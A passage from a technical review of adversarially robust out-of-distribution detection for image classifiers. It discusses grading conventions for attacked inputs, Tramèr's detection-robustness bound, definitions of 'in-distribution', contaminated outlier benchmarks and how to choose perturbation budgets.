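The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 84.48% against PGD and 79.60% against DeepFool. Even against PGD, it accepted 47.81% of the attacked images at the usual threshold. Since PGD had changed nearly all the labels, almost half of the attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector.

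Nor is the Mahalanobis score itself hard to manipulate, as Chen and colleagues showed by attacking it directly.

Lorenz and colleagues call the detection by the Mahalanobis methods partial and conclude that current post-hoc detectors are not ready for real use. They propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks with settings that do not weaken them.
2. Move from small datasets such as CIFAR-10 to larger ones such as ImageNet.
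3. Plan for countermeasures, such as an attacker who approximates the gradients of a detector that hides them.
4. Use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, or attacks that turn outliers into apparent normal inputs.

They want every new detector to pass through at least the first level, and they do not regard the fourth as the ultimate goal for OOD detection. Level 1 is easy to run and would immediately expose the weakness of a detector like the softmax one. But the joint attack belongs to level 4, so a good result at level 1 is little evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker who knows it is there.

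### Should the detector accept the altered sign?

Lorenz and colleagues count it as a mistake when a detector accepts an attacked normal image, while Chen and colleagues count it as a mistake when a detector rejects one.

To support their view, Chen and colleagues ran PGD against the classifier's label with a budget of 1/255. They set each detector to accept 95% of clean images and counted how many attacked images it rejected. The nine detectors and defences rejected between 4.02% and 12.95% on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8.08% on CIFAR-100. Because detectors at this setting reject 5% of clean images anyway, Chen and colleagues conclude that images with such small perturbations are closer to in-distribution than to OOD.

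The low rejection rates are weak evidence that the attacked images are in-distribution, because a detector that an attack has fooled also accepts the image. Maximum softmax probability has the lowest rate, 0.06%, far below the 5% for clean images, which suggests that the attack made the classifier unusually confident. If acceptance showed that an image was in-distribution, the perturbed outliers that fool the same detectors would be in-distribution too. The paper's definition is a stronger argument, because under it a perturbation that preserves an image's meaning does not change whether the image is in-distribution.

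*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* also argues that detectors should accept perturbed normal images, because treating them as outliers causes unnecessary alarms. Its method, SaGD, trains a network on perturbed normal images without auxiliary outliers. It maps the features to a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and uses an optimiser that favours network parameters whose loss hardly changes when they are slightly altered. The OOD score is the distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space.

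The tests ran five standard attacks from a software toolbox on both normal images and outliers, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, SaGD averaged an AUROC of 94.83% and an FPR95 of 27.68% over the clean test and the five attacks, compared with 87.36% and 42.59% for ATD. The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, averaged over six outlier datasets. Jitter, FAB and CW are three other gradient-based attacks.

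| Method | Clean | PGD | Jitter | FAB | FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | 82.90 | 66.18 | 80.07 | 82.90 | 76.37 | 76.06 |
| SaGD | 87.26 | 88.13 | 88.15 | 87.88 | 86.78 | 87.32 |

Four of the five attacks slightly improved SaGD's detection, and FAB left ATD's figure unchanged. An effective attack on the OOD score would not produce these results, since the attacker could always get the clean result by leaving the images alone. The attacks probably targeted the predicted label rather than the distance that SaGD uses for detection. A further test with "adaptive PGD" does not settle the question, because "adaptive" there refers to the step size. The results therefore support the claim that SaGD's score is stable under attacks on the classifier, but they do not show how it would hold up against attacks on the distance.

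Lorenz and colleagues accept that an attacked image is a version of a normal one, and they adopt Chen and colleagues' definition of membership. They add that the attack changes the classifier's attention, the regions of the image that most influence its decision. They measured this with Grad-CAM, which turns the network's gradients into a heat map. But attention is a doubtful basis for detection, because DeepFool changed the label every time and many of its images still had nearly the same heat map as the originals.

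Chen and colleagues seem to want a detector to decide whether an image shows a traffic sign, while Lorenz and colleagues seem to want it to protect the car from a wrong label. Suppose an attacker alters 100 stop signs, the classifier mislabels all of them, and the detector rejects 90. Lorenz and colleagues would count the 90 rejections as successes, while Chen and colleagues would count them as false alarms. The system therefore fails on 10 signs if it is allowed to reject altered signs, and on all 100 if it isn't.

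In this example, Lorenz and colleagues' preference makes more sense for a car with a safe fallback, because accepting the other 90 signs would only give the car 90 wrong labels. It makes less sense when the classifier would have labelled the altered sign correctly, because rejecting the sign then prevents no error. A detector that checks only for tampering cannot distinguish these cases.

A tester can avoid choosing between the two conventions by grading the classifier and detector as one system. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does this with "system robust accuracy", which counts an attacked image as a success for the defense if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector catches it. One of its tests ran an adaptive attack against a detector paired with three adversarially trained classifiers.

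The most robust of them kept the right label on 55.88% of attacked images, and the detection rate was 73.03%. If detection did not depend on whether the label was right, the system would succeed on 55.88% plus 73.03% of the remaining 44.12%, or 88.10%. The measured figure was 83.08%, so the detector caught only about 62% of the mislabelled images. With the two weaker classifiers, the measured figures were 3.41 and 6.23 points higher than calculated. Combining separately measured rates this way can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is.

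### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

Noticing that someone has tampered with a stop sign seems easier than still reading it correctly. Tramèr proves that, with unlimited computing time, this advantage is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Given a system that is robust at distance ε when it may reject altered images, he shows how to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is equally robust at ε/2.

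The new classifier works as follows on a possibly altered image x̂:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the original system is robust on a stop sign x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 is sure to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any other image x′ that the search finds may be a different picture altogether, but it is still close to x. By the triangle inequality,

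d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The original system either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. It accepted x′, so it must have labeled x′ "stop". The new classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, by choosing the nearest valid message.

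The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a system that is robust at ε with the option to reject inputs. The system rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label. It also rejects clean images on which the classifier was not robust, so its clean accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Both constructions require searching every image in a ball, which is not feasible for a deep network. Tramèr offers the theorem as a check on published claims. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a system that may reject images is stronger than it sounds, because it implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at the time.

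He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. For example, the results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 with rejection. That in turn implied a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 without rejection, when the best existing one had 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and later researchers broke several of the defences.

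The same arithmetic applies to the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 99.95% in Lorenz and colleagues' PGD test. With an AUROC that high, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images misses at most about 1% of attacked ones. The network mislabels 23.81% of clean images. The three error rates add up to about 30%, so if PGD were the worst attack, the system would have a robust accuracy of at least 70% at 4/255. That would imply a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at 2/255, but the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier that Tramèr used for comparison reached only 55% at 1/255, and the network in this test was an ordinary one. The FGSM result with the same budget confirms that PGD was not the worst attack on this detector.

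The theorem does not prove that any of the 12 detectors fails. One of them could have been a breakthrough, or unlimited computing time could make robust classification much easier. Tramèr thinks the second possibility is unlikely, because the robustness of current classifiers seems to be limited by data rather than computation, and his construction needs no extra training data. Results for certified defences fit his view. The best certified classifier he cites was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and the best certified system with rejection was robust on 37% at 8/255.

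The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure attacks that replace a patch, such as masked PGD, by the size of the patch, and patch size does not satisfy the inequality.

If the system is not allowed to reject altered stop signs, the classifier must label every image within ε correctly. It is then already robust at the full distance ε, so the theorem is unnecessary.

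Tramèr's definition covers only images that have a correct label, so a system can meet it and still accept every mailbox.

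## Is a perturbed outlier still out-of-distribution?

Chen and colleagues assume that an altered mailbox is still an outlier. They formalize this with a set Ω(x) of the perturbations that preserve the meaning of an image x. If δ is in Ω(x), x + δ has the same semantic label as x, and they infer that it also has the same membership. Their experiments use an ℓ∞ ball in place of Ω(x), because nobody can list every change that preserves an image's meaning.

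The assumption is that a small perturbation preserves an input's meaning, and that an input with the same meaning stays in-distribution or out-of-distribution as before. The second step is true by definition if "in-distribution" only means "shows a known class". But Chen and colleagues also describe the detector's task as deciding whether an input comes from the distribution P, and a distribution is more than a list of classes. An image of a stop sign with adversarial noise still shows a stop sign, but P may never produce that image.

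Karunanayake and colleagues require the detector to give a perturbed input x + δ the answer that is correct for the clean input x. This makes grading easy, but it doesn't show that the answer is still correct after the perturbation. The rule can also contradict itself. If a normal input and an outlier are within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of both, so the rule requires the detector to label it both normal and an outlier.

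### Four meanings of "in-distribution"

Whether an image is in-distribution depends on the definition, and three cases show how. The normal data are CIFAR-10 photographs.

- a house number from SVHN, changed by up to 8/255
- an unaltered CIFAR-100 photograph of a pickup truck, which resembles CIFAR-10's trucks
- a CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer, with adversarial noise of up to 8/255

The most literal definition uses the probability density p of the normal data. An input x is in-distribution if p(x) is above zero, meaning x lies in the support of p, or if p(x) exceeds some chosen level. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) treat the support as smaller than the set of images people can label. People may agree about what an image shows even if natural data would never include it. Adversarial examples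 may be such images, in which case the altered deer would be an outlier.

Suppose every image has only two pixels, and their values are always equal in normal images. The support of the distribution of normal images is then a diagonal line. Raising one value by 8/255 and lowering the other by 8/255 moves a normal image off that line, to where the density is zero, although the image looks much the same.

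Now suppose the camera adds independent Gaussian noise to each value, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The density is then positive everywhere, so the strict rule makes every possible image in-distribution. Requiring a minimum density works better. The noise gives the difference between the two values a standard deviation of about 0.014. The perturbation makes this difference 0.063, or 4.4 standard deviations, where the density is about 19,000 times lower than on the line. The image is an outlier if that density is below the minimum the developer chose.

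Nobody knows the density p for real photographs, and estimates of it can be badly wrong. *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector based on ratios of estimated densities, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The detector's AUROC for images of house numbers was 22.4%, so it usually scored them as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Under a definition by process, an input is in-distribution if the process that generated the normal data also generated that input. An attacker isn't part of that process, so the altered deer is an outlier. The house number and the pickup truck are outliers too, because they come from other collections.

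No detector can apply this definition reliably to one image. If the attacker submits an unchanged deer photograph, its pixels don't show who sent it. A batch of images contains more evidence. Kumar and colleagues' detector measures the distance in a feature space between a group of 50 test samples and a group of 250 normal ones. It then shuffles the pooled samples 100 times and measures the distance again after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger distance than the original grouping, it treats the test samples as outliers. Such a test could show that someone had tampered with a video feed, but not which frames they altered.

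A definition by class depends on what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a labelling oracle O that gives each image its true class, or ⊥ if no class fits. An image x is in-distribution if O(x) is one of the K known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a strict version, in which an outlier must not contain an object from any known class, even in the background. The deer is in-distribution, the house number is not, and the pickup's classification depends on what "truck" means.

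Under the class definition, Chen and colleagues' second step holds, provided that "meaning" covers everything in the picture. If an attacker added a small but recognisable stop sign behind the mailbox, the image would become in-distribution under the strict version, although its main subject would still be a mailbox. The converse fails, because a perturbation that turned the deer into a horse would change the label without changing the membership, since CIFAR-10 has both classes.

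A definition by action asks whether the system ought to act on the classifier's output. Chen and colleagues come close to it in their traffic-sign example, which is about what the car does, but they don't propose it as a definition. One way to write it is that x is in-distribution when

harm(f(x), O(x)) ≤ c,

where the left side is the harm from acting on the label f(x), and c is the harm from using the fallback. Suppose that a correct label does no harm, a wrong one costs 10 and the fallback costs 1. The system should then act on the altered deer if f still labels it "deer", and use the fallback if f labels it "horse". Retraining f could therefore change which images are in-distribution.

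| Definition | House number, altered | Pickup truck, unaltered | Deer, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict support | out | depends on whether the normal data could include pickups | out |
| Process | out | out | out |
| Class | out, unless a known class has appeared | depends on what "truck" means | in, unless no known class is recognisable |
| Action | out, if acting on its label would do more harm than the fallback | depends on the harm from calling it a truck | depends on the label f gives it |

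### When is rejecting a normal image correct?

A detector that rejects a perturbed stop sign has raised a false alarm under the class definition, but under the strict support definition it is correct if the perturbation moved the image outside the support. If every perturbation does this, an ID→OOD attack cannot succeed, because rejecting the image would always be correct.

Kumar and colleagues follow the strict convention. Their detector is meant to flag images without any known class, normal images with invisible adversarial changes, and normal images with visible corruption that leaves the content intact. They tested it on frames from Atari games, altered to make a game-playing program choose bad moves. With changes of at most 0.0008, the AUROC for separating altered frames from unaltered ones was 98.5% for Breakout and 93.8% for Enduro. Kumar and colleagues count this as robustness, but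 Chen and colleagues would count it as a severe false-alarm problem.

If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0008 would be about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The altered frames would then literally lie outside the support, because no ordinary 8-bit image has such values. Rounding each value to the nearest step would remove the perturbation completely, so the attack would matter only if the attacker could alter the values after the system had decoded the image.

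The best argument for the strict convention is that developers measure a classifier's accuracy on images from P. A test accuracy of 95% does not guarantee the same accuracy on images outside the support of P, and adversarial examples show how badly the classifier can fail on them. Rejecting these images keeps the system within the conditions its developer tested.

A drawback of the convention is that it also treats harmlessly changed inputs as outliers. Kumar and colleagues would count the blurry dog as an outlier, although Zhang and colleagues keep it in-distribution. A car that followed this rule might reject a stop sign in fog even when its classifier could identify the sign. The argument about untested conditions supports rejecting inputs that f is likely to misclassify, which is closer to the action definition than to strict support.

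### Can a small perturbation change what an image shows?

Under the class definition, the preservation assumption depends on whether a perturbation within the budget can add or remove a recognisable class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, show that a perturbation can add visible features of a class. They used a 500-step gradient attack to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class within a given ℓ2 radius, then looked at the resulting images.

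With an ordinary network, confidence rose sharply but the image gained only high-frequency noise. With networks trained to resist perturbations, the images gained pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and trucks, and antlers for deer. This is probably because a robust network responds little to faint noise, so the attacker has to add something that resembles the class.

These features appeared at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Augustin and colleagues question whether developers should enforce robustness beyond that radius. They add that such images are no longer "adversarial" in the usual sense, because the true class has changed or become ambiguous.

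Augustin and colleagues then started the attack from outliers, with radii from 0.5 to 3. All the robust networks they compared for CIFAR-10 produced features of the target class. Networks trained only on perturbed normal images were often overconfident before strong features were visible. Their own method, RATIO, also trains on perturbed outliers, and its networks generally became confident only when recognisable features were present.

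If an attack adds antlers to an outlier, high confidence on the resulting image is not clearly a mistake, but the usual test counts it as one. In Augustin and colleagues' test, the attacker could move each outlier by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.0. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, RATIO's AUROC fell from 95.0% to 84.3%, and an ordinary network's fell from 94.2% to 1.6%. The ordinary network's drop almost certainly reflects real errors, since attacks on it mostly add noise. Some of RATIO's drop could come from images that are no longer outliers. The preservation assumption, that a perturbed outlier is still an outlier, is therefore least reliable for the most robust detectors. How often it fails is unknown, because the evidence here consists of example pictures, with no count of what people saw in them.

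Tramèr and colleagues asked people to label altered images of handwritten digits. For each original image, their algorithm found the closest image of a different digit in the dataset, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original to look more like that image, within a set limit. The researchers made 100 images this way for each type of attack, and one of them also altered 50 by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

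| Perturbation | Label changed, algorithm | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, changed by any amount | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People were much more consistent on unaltered digits. They all gave the same label to 98 of 100 images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Of the 100 images in the table's first row, 34 kept their original label. The paper reports that another 18 had no agreed label, although the three groups add up to 107. The images without agreement matter for OOD detection because a digit that nobody can identify may no longer belong to any of the ten classes.

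The same images show a limitation of certified robustness. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label on only 63%. On the handmade images, it matched the human label on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumes the original label stays correct under every change within the limit.

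A guarantee for outliers could have the same flaw. GOOD certifies low confidence within 0.3 of an outlier for its handwritten-digit detector, so the guarantee would be wrong wherever that ball contains a readable digit. Tramèr and colleagues' rates don't show how common this is, because they started from digits and turned them into other digits. For an outlier x, the relevant distance is

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) ≠ ⊥ },

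the smallest perturbation that makes a known class appear. The assumption holds for x only if the budget is below ε*(x).

A model that relies on the wrong feature can look robust even to perturbations that change the true class. In a simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' example, x₁ is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true class. Another feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the dataset. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore gets nearly perfect robust accuracy, although the attacker can change the true class of every input. A detector could get a similarly misleading score if it relied on how the normal images were framed or lit.

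Replacing the ball with a more exact Ω(x) is hard because it requires knowing what every altered image shows. Tramèr and colleagues prove a related result, that finding a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

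The ℓ2 norm is a poor measure of how much an image visibly changes. In one example, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible.

Perturbations within the budget most tests use for CIFAR-10 can also change how people label an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 74% of images correctly under a strong set of ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. They showed people attacked images that had fooled the network and, from this small study, estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. If all of those are among the 26% that fooled the network, they make up more than a third of its apparent errors. But the study used normal images attacked to fool a classifier,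 so the rate for outliers could be higher or lower.

It is debatable whether such an image has changed class or only fooled people. If human judgement defines the class, an image that fools people has changed class. If the class depends on what was in front of the camera, a photograph of a horse is still a photograph of a horse, whatever people see in it. Suppose an attacker alters a car's camera image of a mailbox until everyone who looks at it sees a stop sign. A detector that receives only the image has little basis for rejecting it, but there is no stop sign on the road, so the car has no need to stop.

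### Outlier test sets that already contain normal images

Some "outliers" contain an object from a known class before anyone perturbs them. To check outlier test sets for ImageNet-1K, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each set and ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7%. The table gives the share of images that contained an object from one of ImageNet-1K's thousand classes.

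| Outlier test set | Contains a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the categories themselves. For example, Places has a hayfield category, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. Other overlap is incidental, as when a picture of a striped texture shows a zebra, or a picture of the sky contains a plane. Removing overlapping categories therefore isn't enough. Textures was still about 20% contaminated after other researchers removed four such categories.

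Suppose a perfect detector treats every image with a known class like an ordinary normal image. With its threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it would also accept about 95% of the 57.0% of Species images with a known class, giving an FPR95 of 54%. Its AUROC would be about 71.5%, because it would rank the true outliers correctly and do no better than chance on the rest. If an attack raised the share of accepted Species images from 54% to 60%, a tester unaware of the contamination would report a 60% failure rate, even though the attack caused at most 6 percentage points of it.

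Contamination can also make better models score worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with too little confidence for the image to be accepted, which counted as a success. Removing the contaminated images from the researchers' Species sample lowered the Vision Transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance.

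They built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 outlier classes, and checked every image themselves. ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

The audit's rates apply only to ImageNet-1K. Textures and Places also serve as outliers for CIFAR-10, but ten classes leave much less room for overlap than a thousand. Kumar and colleagues state that Tiny ImageNet contains all ten CIFAR-10 classes and give this as one reason their detector's AUROC on that pair was only 55.6%, but they don't report how many images are affected. Outlier exposure reached 98.4% in the same comparison. That AUROC would be impossible if more than about 3% of the Tiny ImageNet images showed CIFAR-10 classes and scored like ordinary CIFAR-10 images. However, these images might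 score differently, because shrinking them could leave traces that a detector picks up.

### Which definition does each threat model need?

An OOD→ID attack makes sense under all four definitions, though three of them have exceptions. Under the process definition, an altered mailbox image is always an outlier. Under strict support, it remains one unless the attacker turns it into an image that the normal data could include. Under the class definition, it remains one as long as no known class has appeared in it, and under the action definition, as long as acting on the label would still do more harm than the fallback.

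An ID→OOD attack makes sense only under the class or action definition. Under the process definition, and usually under strict support, an altered stop sign is already an outlier, so rejecting it is correct. Under the action definition, rejecting the sign is a false alarm only if the classifier would have read it correctly, or if the fallback does more harm than the wrong label would.

Evaluating a two-sided attack requires one definition of out-of-distribution that holds for both normal images and outliers. Under the usual grading, a detector should accept every altered normal image and reject every altered outlier, and only the class definition fits this rule. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore best read as measuring whether a detector recognises known classes under attack, even though they describe the task in terms of a distribution.

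Tramèr's rule for joint attacks lets the system either label an altered normal image correctly or reject it, so the rule doesn't require deciding whether the image is still in-distribution. Lorenz and colleagues' test requires the detector to reject every attacked image. This fits the process definition, and it fits the action definition when the attack has changed the label and the fallback is safe.

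### What would a labelling study of perturbed outliers have to measure?

The studies above don't measure how often people see a known class in an outlier after an attack when they saw none before. To measure this, researchers would have to let people answer "none of these", since a forced choice among ten classes would make every outlier look in-distribution. They would also have to ask about the whole picture, because a known object in the background counts under the strict class definition.

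People should also label the outliers before the attack, because they may call some pickups trucks even when the images are unperturbed. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size would show whether it adds class features or just makes the picture harder to read. The researchers should attack both ordinary and robust networks, since Augustin and colleagues found class features mainly with robust ones. They would need experts to label fine distinctions. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues count the northern elephant seal as an outlier because it isn't a sea lion, and many people could not tell the two apart.

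Suppose the attack gets 40 of 100 outliers accepted, and people see a known class in 10 of those 40 perturbed images. The attack has clearly succeeded on the other 30. The 10 are unsettled, because the perturbation ball around each original outlier may contain another image that the detector accepts and in which people see no known class. To settle these cases, the researchers would have to search again from those 10 outliers, discarding any image in which people recognise a known class.

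## How large should the perturbation budget be?

On CIFAR-10 alone, researchers have tested robust OOD detectors with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and RATIO with an ℓ2 budget. The table gives the main budgets for each method.

| Method | Norm | Budget | Normal data | Inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | traffic signs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | both together |
| GOOD | ℓ∞ | 0.01 | CIFAR-10 | outliers |
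| GOOD | ℓ∞ | 0.03 | SVHN | outliers |
| GOOD | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | handwritten digits | outliers |
| ATOM | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | outliers |
| RATIO | ℓ2 | 1.0 | CIFAR-10 | outliers |
| ATD | ℓ∞ | up to 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | normal images, outliers, both together |
| HALO | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | normal images, outliers, both together |
| ROSS | ℓ∞ | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | normal images and outliers separately |

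Budgets that look the same may differ slightly. An 8-bit image stores each value in steps of 1/255, so the budget of 0.01 that Bitterwolf and colleagues use for GOOD is 2.55 steps. An attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image can change each value by at most two steps. GOOD's budget of 0.03 for SVHN is 7.65 steps, so its guarantee does not cover an attack with a budget of 8/255.

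A small budget is good for showing that a detector is weak, but showing that it is robust calls for a large one. An attacker who can fool a detector with changes of 1/255 can also fool it with any larger budget, which allows all the same changes. For the same reason, a detector that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 1/255, but one that is robust at 1/255 may fail at 8/255. Chen and colleagues used 1/255 for both purposes. Their results are strong evidence that outlier exposure is fragile and much weaker evidence that ALOE is robust.

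Azizmalayeri and colleagues also object to such small budgets. They say in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that earlier researchers chose small budgets to protect classification accuracy. That reason concerns the defence rather than what an attacker can do.

### How the budget changes a ranking

Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked HALO and six other methods with a range of budgets. HALO did best in every test except the one where the attacker changed only outliers, by at most 1/255. In that test, ATOM did slightly better.

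On clean images, ATOM's AUROC averages 96.7% over the six outlier datasets, compared with 91.1% for HALO. When the outliers are attacked with a budget of 8/255, ATOM averages 64.6% and HALO 79.6%. HALO gives up some clean performance for robustness, so it outperforms ATOM only when the attacker's budget is large enough.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues say that HALO is significantly better at all "realistic" budgets, a category that excludes 1/255. An operator who expects only very faint changes to outliers might still choose ATOM, provided nobody can alter the normal images. When the attacker changed the normal images by up to 8/255, ATOM's average AUROC was 9.5%.

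The tests by Stoica and colleagues contain another reversal. The table gives AUROC in percent for two detectors built on the fDBD score, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Detector | Inputs attacked | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO with fDBD | normal images | 82.65 | 72.38 | 54.11 |
| ROSS with fDBD | normal images | 80.98 | 74.34 | 59.10 |
| PRO with fDBD | outliers | 74.88 | 47.59 | 19.62 |
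| ROSS with fDBD | outliers | 81.02 | 74.58 | 58.81 |

When the attack perturbs normal images, PRO leads at a budget of 2/255 and ROSS leads at the two larger budgets. The change in ranking also depends on the measure, because ROSS already has the better FPR95 at 2/255 (52.46% against 54.07%).

Chen and colleagues varied the budget too. Their traffic-sign results, again in AUROC, come from attacks on normal images and outliers together.

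| Training method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.09 | 83.06 | 68.62 | 66.91 |
| Adversarial training on normal images only | 94.83 | 89.92 | 80.85 | 81.17 |
| ALOE | 98.95 | 95.90 | 91.21 | 89.52 |

At a budget of 1/255, outlier exposure beats adversarial training, even though it never trains the network on perturbed images. At 2/255, outlier exposure is almost seven points behind. Someone who saw only the 1/255 results could conclude that adversarial training on normal images does not help with traffic signs.

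The second row's AUROC rises slightly between 3/255 and 4/255, and on CIFAR-10 ALOE's rises from 73.46% to 75.52%. A fixed network cannot become more robust when the attacker's budget increases. Chen and colleagues probably retrained these networks for each budget, since the number of attack steps in their training depends on ε. If so, the row describes four different networks and doesn't show how any one of them fails as the budget increases. The same pattern could also occur if the attack missed more effective perturbations at 4/255.

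### Converting between norms

For a perturbation δ of an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes. The right inequality becomes an equality when every value changes by the same amount ε, because the length is then √(d · ε²) = ε√d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can therefore have an ℓ2 length of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

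| ℓ∞ budget | Image | Number of values | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.55 |
| 8/255 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| 0.3 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 8.40 |
| 1/255 | 384 × 384, colour | 442,368 | 2.61 |

The last row is the budget in Fort's attack on enlarged images. His budget of 1/255 allows a larger ℓ2 change than 8/255 does on a small image, so an ℓ∞ budget means little unless the tester also reports the image size.

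RATIO's ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is neither stricter nor looser overall than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because each allows changes that the other forbids. An attacker who changes every value equally under the ℓ2 budget can move each by at most 0.018, or about 4.6/255, which is less than 8/255 allows. But the ℓ2 budget also lets him change a single value from 0 to 1, which 8/255 forbids.

A guarantee therefore becomes much weaker when converted to the other norm. An ℓ2 guarantee needs a radius of 1.74 to cover all ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, while an ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 covers all ℓ2 changes only up to length 0.031. This is probably partly why Bitterwolf and colleagues report that an earlier method, which guarantees low confidence on ℓ2-type balls around random noise, gives only weak guarantees against ℓ∞ attacks. In a proof about ATOM, Chen and colleagues likewise treat an ℓ∞ change of ε as an ℓ2 change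 of up to ε√d. Their guarantee requires ε√d to stay small, but it doubles when the number of pixels quadruples.

A longer perturbation also doesn't necessarily do more damage. ROSS adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its copies of an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, roughly three times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Yet it lowers the AUROC far less than an attacker's much shorter perturbation.

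### On what grounds can a tester choose a budget?

Most papers justify their budget by saying that the perturbation is invisible. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe changes of 0.01 to CIFAR-10 images as hardly visible, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that images do not change perceptibly even at 8/255. If both are right, any budget up to 8/255 is acceptable, and invisibility gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also doesn't justify the budget of 0.3 used for handwritten digits, where the change is easy to see.

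Whether a perturbation is visible matters only if someone inspects the input, and nobody inspects each frame that a car's camera records. Someone who did would see the altered frame without the original, so they would notice a change that looks wrong but could miss a large one that looks natural.

A better basis for choosing the budget is that the perturbation should not change the image's meaning, because the scoring depends on that meaning staying the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' small study suggests that a budget of 8/255 is already too large for some normal images.

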